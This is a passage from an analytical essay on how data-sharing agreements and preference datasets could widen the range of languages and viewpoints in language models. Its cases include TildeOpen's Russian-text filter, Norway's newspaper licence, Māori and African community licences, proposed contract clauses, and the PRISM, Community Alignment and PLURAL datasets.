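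Some of the opinions in the deleted text were probably sincere, too, even if censorship hides how many Russians share them. Removing the subject makes the model's views less like the Russian government's and perhaps also less like the Russian public's. Many people would still prefer that result because they think a model shouldn't learn contempt for a minority, however popular that contempt is. That moral argument is a stronger case for this part of the filter than the claim that the text is unrepresentative.

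Tilde also applied its standard unevenly. It filtered only Russian text by topic because, it said, media in the corpus's other languages can express a range of views. But the corpus also contains 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish, and Turkey's government has considerable influence over the country's largest news outlets. Applying the standard consistently would mean checking for state control in every language and keeping independent writing on the same subjects.

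Nobody knows how much the filter changed the model. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test TildeOpen for political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still repeat Russian propaganda. Training a second full-sized model without the filter would have been too expensive. Comparing two smaller models, one trained with the filter and one without, could show whether the filter makes answers less supportive of the war, and whether it also makes answers in Russian less like those of independent Russian writers.

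### Iceland and OpenAI

Iceland's cooperation with OpenAI is the oldest of these cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI seeks large, socially relevant datasets for future AI models* reported that OpenAI was already working with the Icelandic government when it publicly invited other data partners in 2023. A national partner gave OpenAI the Icelandic datasets used for GPT-4, but OpenAI did not say in its invitation how large they were, who had written the text or how much GPT-4 improved. The case therefore supports the claim that a small country can get a large company's attention, but not any particular estimate of what the country gained.

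Icelandic text now also gets into new models without such negotiations. Aurora, the Norwegian corpus, contains 618 million words of Icelandic, mostly from public collections of web pages and PDFs. That is 12 times as much as in all six Sámi languages combined, even though Norway's agreement names Sámi as one of its purposes and doesn't mention Icelandic. TildeOpen's corpus has 1.7 billion tokens of Icelandic, which the team repeated to reach 3.9 billion.

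Support for Icelandic is still uneven among open models. Bergmanis and colleagues had to leave it out of one comparison because some of the other models didn't support it. *SAGA* (2026) tested a method for improving grammar in Nordic languages, including Icelandic, on several open models. After training, the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had the best grammar scores, beating a model ten times its size. It had learned from Nordic text during pretraining. For a small language, getting text into pretraining may matter more than waiting for larger models, at least for grammar.

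These results don't show how well OpenAI's current models handle Icelandic. Even if ChatGPT wrote excellent Icelandic today, that would be weak evidence that the original partnership helped, because OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since and could have collected far more Icelandic from the web.

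## How an agreement could be written to widen representation

The case for negotiated access has four premises: developers lack access to useful text, deals give them access, they train on the text, and speakers of the language benefit. Norway's newspaper agreement supports the second and third premises in that country, since the National Library trained Borealis 2 on the licensed text. In other countries, a lot depends on the agreement's terms.

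There is good evidence that useful text is inaccessible. Independent broadcasters, for example, have almost disappeared from the English pages that Common Crawl collects. Stefaan Verhulst, a research professor at New York University, describes a wider "data winter" in an interview published alongside *Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Executive Branch* (Santos, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026). He blames anxiety about AI companies extracting data, confusion over policy, geopolitical divisions and privatisation. He gives no figures, and much of the data he means would be of little use for training a language model. His remedy is "governed accessibility", which means letting others use data on agreed conditions instead of publishing it or withholding it. A data-sharing deal is one way to set those conditions.

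### Languages without a deal

Governments with something to offer are most likely to get good terms. Zambia had copper when it bargained with the United States over health data, and Norway has a well-stocked national library and the money to pay publishers. Speakers of a language that no state supports may have nothing comparable to offer, and a deal for a neighbouring language could leave them worse off.

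Suppose a corpus holds 900 units of text in a majority language, 60 in language B and 40 in language C. A deal then adds 60 units of B. The table shows how each language's share of training changes under four rules.

| Rule | B before | B after | C before | C after | Majority language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares follow the amount of text | 6% | 11.3% | 4% | 3.8% | 84.9% |
| B and C share a fixed 10% | 6% | 7.5% | 4% | 2.5% | 90% |
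| Fixed 10%, with a floor of 4% for C | 6% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 90% |
| Floor of 4% for C, at the majority language's expense | 6% | 7.5% | 4% | 4% | 88.5% |

When shares follow the amount of text, C loses very little. A developer that trained once on everything would still use all 40 units of C. C loses more if the developer reserves a fixed 10% for minority languages, perhaps to protect its scores in the majority language, because B's gain then comes entirely from C. In a training run of 1,000 units, the developer would use only 25 units of C, compared with all 40 before the deal.

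A guaranteed floor for C prevents this, but another language's share has to shrink. If the 10% stays fixed, B has the same share as before the deal. Its text would be more varied, but B's government might see little reason to negotiate. If the majority language's share falls by 1.5 percentage points instead, B keeps its gain and C keeps its share. Negotiators should therefore specify in the floor clause which language's share will be reduced.

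Neither B's government nor the developer has much reason to propose such a clause. An outside funder might propose one, for example by offering to pay for B's corpus only if the developer protects C. A clause modelled on trade treaties could instead oblige the developer to offer the same terms to any other language community that asks. C's speakers would then have a right to a deal, but they would still need an archive and lawyers to use it.

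C might also gain without any clause if it is closely related to B, because some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. But opinions can carry over too, as they did from Chinese state news to answers in Japanese. C's speakers could end up with a model that writes their language better but favours their larger neighbour's views when the two disagree.

Local developers can also lose out. Tarkowski (2026) points out in *noodl. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, that large companies can combine an open African-language dataset with their own data and computing power and release a product before local developers can. Equal access may therefore help the speakers of a language while hurting the local companies that hoped to serve them.

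### People the signatory does not represent

A ministry or a publishers' association can agree to share text without asking the people who wrote it. The agreement between the National Library of Norway and Kopinor can even cover rightsholders whom Kopinor doesn't represent. It relies on an extended collective licence under Norwegian copyright law, which applies only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor for this purpose. The licence makes the archive more complete, but it adds only work that newspapers chose to print.

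Where the state controls the press, a complete archive could make representation worse, because scripted news strongly affected a model's answers about China. An agreement could require text from several publishers that are independent of the government and limit each owner's share of the total. A 25% limit would require at least four owners. The clause should count owners instead of titles, since one group can publish dozens of newspapers. It should also let the developer add text from exiled outlets without the government's consent. A government that censors its press would probably refuse to sign, and the developer might then do better without the deal.

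Community licences start from the people who supplied the data. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five Māori tribes. Its article *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes how the broadcaster digitised thousands of hours of recordings and developed a tool that transcribes spoken Māori. Its Kaitiakitanga Licence makes the broadcaster a guardian of the data, not its owner, and requires that any benefit flow back to the source. Te Hiku Media doesn't release the data openly and handles requests for access according to Māori custom.

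Companies and researchers who want to use Te Hiku Media's language tools in their own software must sign a legally binding licence agreement. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the licence forbids surveillance, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora. The law offers little further support, because New Zealand has no statute on Māori data sovereignty and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The government has nevertheless made the licence the default for Māori cultural content developed with a government lab, with Te Hiku Media's permission (Digital.govt.nz, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*).

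The licence does more to protect consent than to improve the quality of Māori in widely used chatbots. Commercial developers can't train on recordings they never receive, and the ban on building corpora removes another way to get training data. Te Hiku Media would probably accept this limitation, since it wants Māori to build their own tools. Its archive also concentrates on highly proficient speakers, many of them elders, while 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so it doesn't represent the full range of Māori opinion. A model trained on it might produce excellent Māori but poorly reflect what a 25-year-old in Auckland thinks about marriage.

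*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) introduced the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which keeps data open but sets more conditions for users in rich countries. As Tarkowski explains, anyone in a country that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use the data on ordinary open terms, which require them to credit the source and share adaptations under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the data provider chooses, such as money, computing time or training. The licence has no general ban on commercial use.

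According to *NOODL*, a project page from the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, Maseno University applied the licence in 2025 to speech data in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. The people who had helped create the dataset worked out the sharing terms in workshops and chose the licence themselves, which is far closer to consent than a minister signing on their behalf. At her own workshops, Okorie noticed that many language-technology researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them.

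It is unclear whether a community could enforce the benefit clause against a large company. Tarkowski also notes that the licence lacks worked examples of acceptable benefits and that its stricter terms don't apply to China, so a major Chinese AI company gets the same terms as a student in Nairobi. The South African lab Lelapa AI preferred to separate users in Africa from everyone else, and its own licence does so. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes that licence and a dataset of isiXhosa speech released under it. According to *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents another South African speech dataset, Esethu puts licensing revenue into further data and local jobs.

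At least three datasets use the Nwulite Obodo licence, although Tarkowski describes it as having only one. They include *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, and Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), a corpus of radio recordings from northern Uganda. The Ugandan corpus so far has about 350 clips, all in English, so it does not yet widen representation for Acholi or Lugbara speakers.

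Each new licence can also make datasets harder to combine. If two different licences both require adaptations to keep the original terms, a developer may be unable to merge the datasets lawfully. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) analyses the compatibility of licences for corpora in low-resource African languages. A large company might skip a small dataset with unusual terms. *Swivuriso* warns that access restrictions also hold back researchers in poorer countries, whom these licences should help.

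### Making sure the developer uses the text

A developer can accept an archive and never train on it. Under the Norwegian agreement, the library alone decides which publications it uses for which models. The main text sets no minimum weight for the material in training, requires no agreed tests and provides for no outside audit. That may not matter much in Norway, because the library is a public body whose task is to build good Norwegian models. A company that sells one chatbot in a hundred countries has less reason to work on Norwegian.

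A clause on minimum sampling weight would need careful wording. In the earlier example of 8 billion Estonian tokens added to 10 trillion others, guaranteeing the Estonian text 1% of training would force the developer to repeat it almost 13 times, well beyond the three or four passes after which Tilde saw a growing risk of memorisation. Four passes would give it only 0.32%. A guaranteed share of the last phase of pretraining would be better, because text tends to have more influence then. If that phase had 500 billion tokens, one pass over the Estonian text would fill 1.6% of it.

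To check the weight, the partner would need a provenance record stating, for each document, who wrote it, who controlled the publisher, how the developer obtained it and how often the model saw it. In Norway, the library already keeps a record of deleted articles that rightsholders can ask to see, and it could keep a similar record of the articles it trains on. The agreement's reporting clause currently promises Kopinor information about the dataset only for distributing the money. For African datasets, Nwulite Obodo's creators promote a "split sheet" that lists each contributor's role and percentage contribution.

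A partner without access to the developer's records could still test whether the articles it supplied were used in training. Before delivering an archive, the partner would withhold a random 1% of the articles. After training, it would measure how well the model predicts the delivered and withheld articles. Other websites should have copied both groups about equally often, because the split was random. If the model predicted the delivered articles clearly better, the developer would almost certainly have trained on them.

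This test would need thousands of articles, because a text the model has seen once leaves only a faint trace. It would also need the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal, so the agreement would have to guarantee access to these probabilities. Even then, the test would be better at detecting whether the articles were used than at measuring how heavily they were weighted. An outside auditor would have to inspect the training logs to measure that.

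The agreement could specify tests to measure whether the shared text improved the model. Results should be reported separately for each of the partner's languages, since an average could hide a decline in Northern Sámi behind a gain in Bokmål. Speakers of each language should write the test questions, and an independent body should keep them secret so that the developer can't train on them.

These clauses also need a remedy. The Norwegian agreement gives a party in material breach 30 days to fix it before the other can terminate. That is of little use when a company has just spent months training a model without the partner's text. The partner would have more leverage if it delivered its archive in instalments, each only after an audit of the previous model.

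The next table shows which of these terms someone has already adopted. The proposals are absent from the main text of the Norwegian agreement.

| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| The corpus must remain representative in volume, language, genre and period | Signed, in Norway |
| Rightsholders can withdraw works and inspect the record of deletions | Signed, in Norway |
| The parties meet regularly to monitor the agreement | Signed, in Norway |
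| Users may not mine Māori data or build Māori corpora | Signed by users of Te Hiku Media's tools |
| Users in rich countries must provide a benefit first | In a published licence that several datasets use |
| Floor for languages outside the deal | Proposal |
| Limit on any one owner's share of the text | Proposal |
| Minimum sampling weight | Proposal |
| Record of how often the model saw each document | Proposal |
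| Agreed tests in each of the partner's languages | Proposal |
| Outside audit of the training logs | Proposal |

### Two-party deals and shared pools

Governments don't have to negotiate with developers one at a time. Rogerson, Rahim and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of data sharing: between two parties, by one holder with many users, and among many holders and users. Norway's library has a two-party deal with Kopinor, while Estonia's language institute offers one collection to many developers. The EU's Alliance for Language Technologies, a consortium of member states, is an attempt at sharing among many holders and users.

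A pool saves a lot of negotiation. If 24 language institutes each signed with ten developers, they would need 240 agreements, but only 34 if all the institutes and developers joined a pool with common terms. Common terms would also avoid clashes between licences. In the earlier example, C's speakers could join on the same terms as B's, and the members could write a floor for small languages into the rules.

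But a developer could take the whole pool and still leave out the languages it doesn't care about. Each member would also find it harder to insist on extra weight for its own language, because the others would want the same. And since the pool's members would still be governments, Basque speakers would depend on the Spanish or French government to represent them, and both have a larger language to promote.

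Setting the same terms for every user would bring back the problem that Nwulite Obodo tries to solve, because a company with a vast number of chips can do far more with the same text than a university can. Pools would also still need good domestic law. Rogerson and colleagues treat data-protection legislation and a regulator as prerequisites for any such project, and some of the countries that signed health agreements with the United States would struggle to meet that standard.

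The two forms could be combined. A pool could hold the text on common terms, while each government negotiated separately with developers over how much weight its languages get and how models are tested in them. The text would stay available to everyone, and each government would still have something specific to bargain for.

### Asking people for their judgments

Even a developer that uses the text well may produce a model that is fluent in a language without reflecting its speakers' values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that calls regional models "fluent but foreign" because they had learned the local language but still reflected American values. Developers can also ask people which of several answers they prefer and use their choices in post-training. Two public datasets of this kind are PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), and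 Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between answers | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a demographically balanced sample | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

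PRISM asked people about divisive topics and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom. Its participants come from many countries, but all of them speak English. Agarwal and colleagues note that more than 65% are white and over 40% come from the United States or Britain. Community Alignment has far more text in languages other than English, but only two of its countries, Brazil and India, are outside Europe and North America.

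Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests that reflected either traditional or secular values, or that stressed either security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country. The researchers put the same requests to 21 models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

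This uniformity is a problem for PRISM, because people can't choose an answer that no model has written. Zhang and colleagues tried fine-tuning models towards each set of values on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, but it barely worked. They then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". After fine-tuning on those, the models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but not that any model learned what Indians or Brazilians want.

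Community Alignment uses this method to produce its answers. Its raters show little sign of rewarding flattery, which is one worry about human ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in the English part of the dataset, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%.

The evidence that Community Alignment brings a model closer to a country's values is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues used it to train a small Llama model, then measured how far its answers were from each country's scores in GLOBE, a survey of middle managers. The model's answers moved moderately closer to India's scores but not to Brazil's, although there was more training data for Brazil.

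Their own dataset, PLURAL, contains about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for 20 countries, which a language model produced from survey responses. Training on it reduced the distance by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Indian evaluators tended to find the PLURAL-trained model's answers more typical of their country than those of the model trained on Community Alignment, with an estimated probability of 0.62 that they would favor the PLURAL-trained model. In Brazil it was 0.52, about the same as chance. The comparison used the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference in ordinary use is probably smaller.

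The models trained on PLURAL for different countries remained very similar, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. The dataset also reproduces whatever people said in the survey, including that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women. A partner government would have to decide whether it wants a model to repeat such views. A model that treats every Indian user as holding the average Indian opinion would also stereotype them. An agreement could instead require a test of whether the model can fairly explain the main positions in a country when asked.

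Ratings can represent a population better than newspapers can, because a statistics office can recruit a panel that includes immigrants, farmers and people who despise the government, most of whom will never publish an article. Developers also use ratings in post-training, which can hide or reverse what a model learned from raw text. But ratings teach a model little vocabulary and few local facts, and people can only judge answers they can read. In a language that models still write badly, a panel would spend its time comparing broken sentences, so a developer would need text in that language first.
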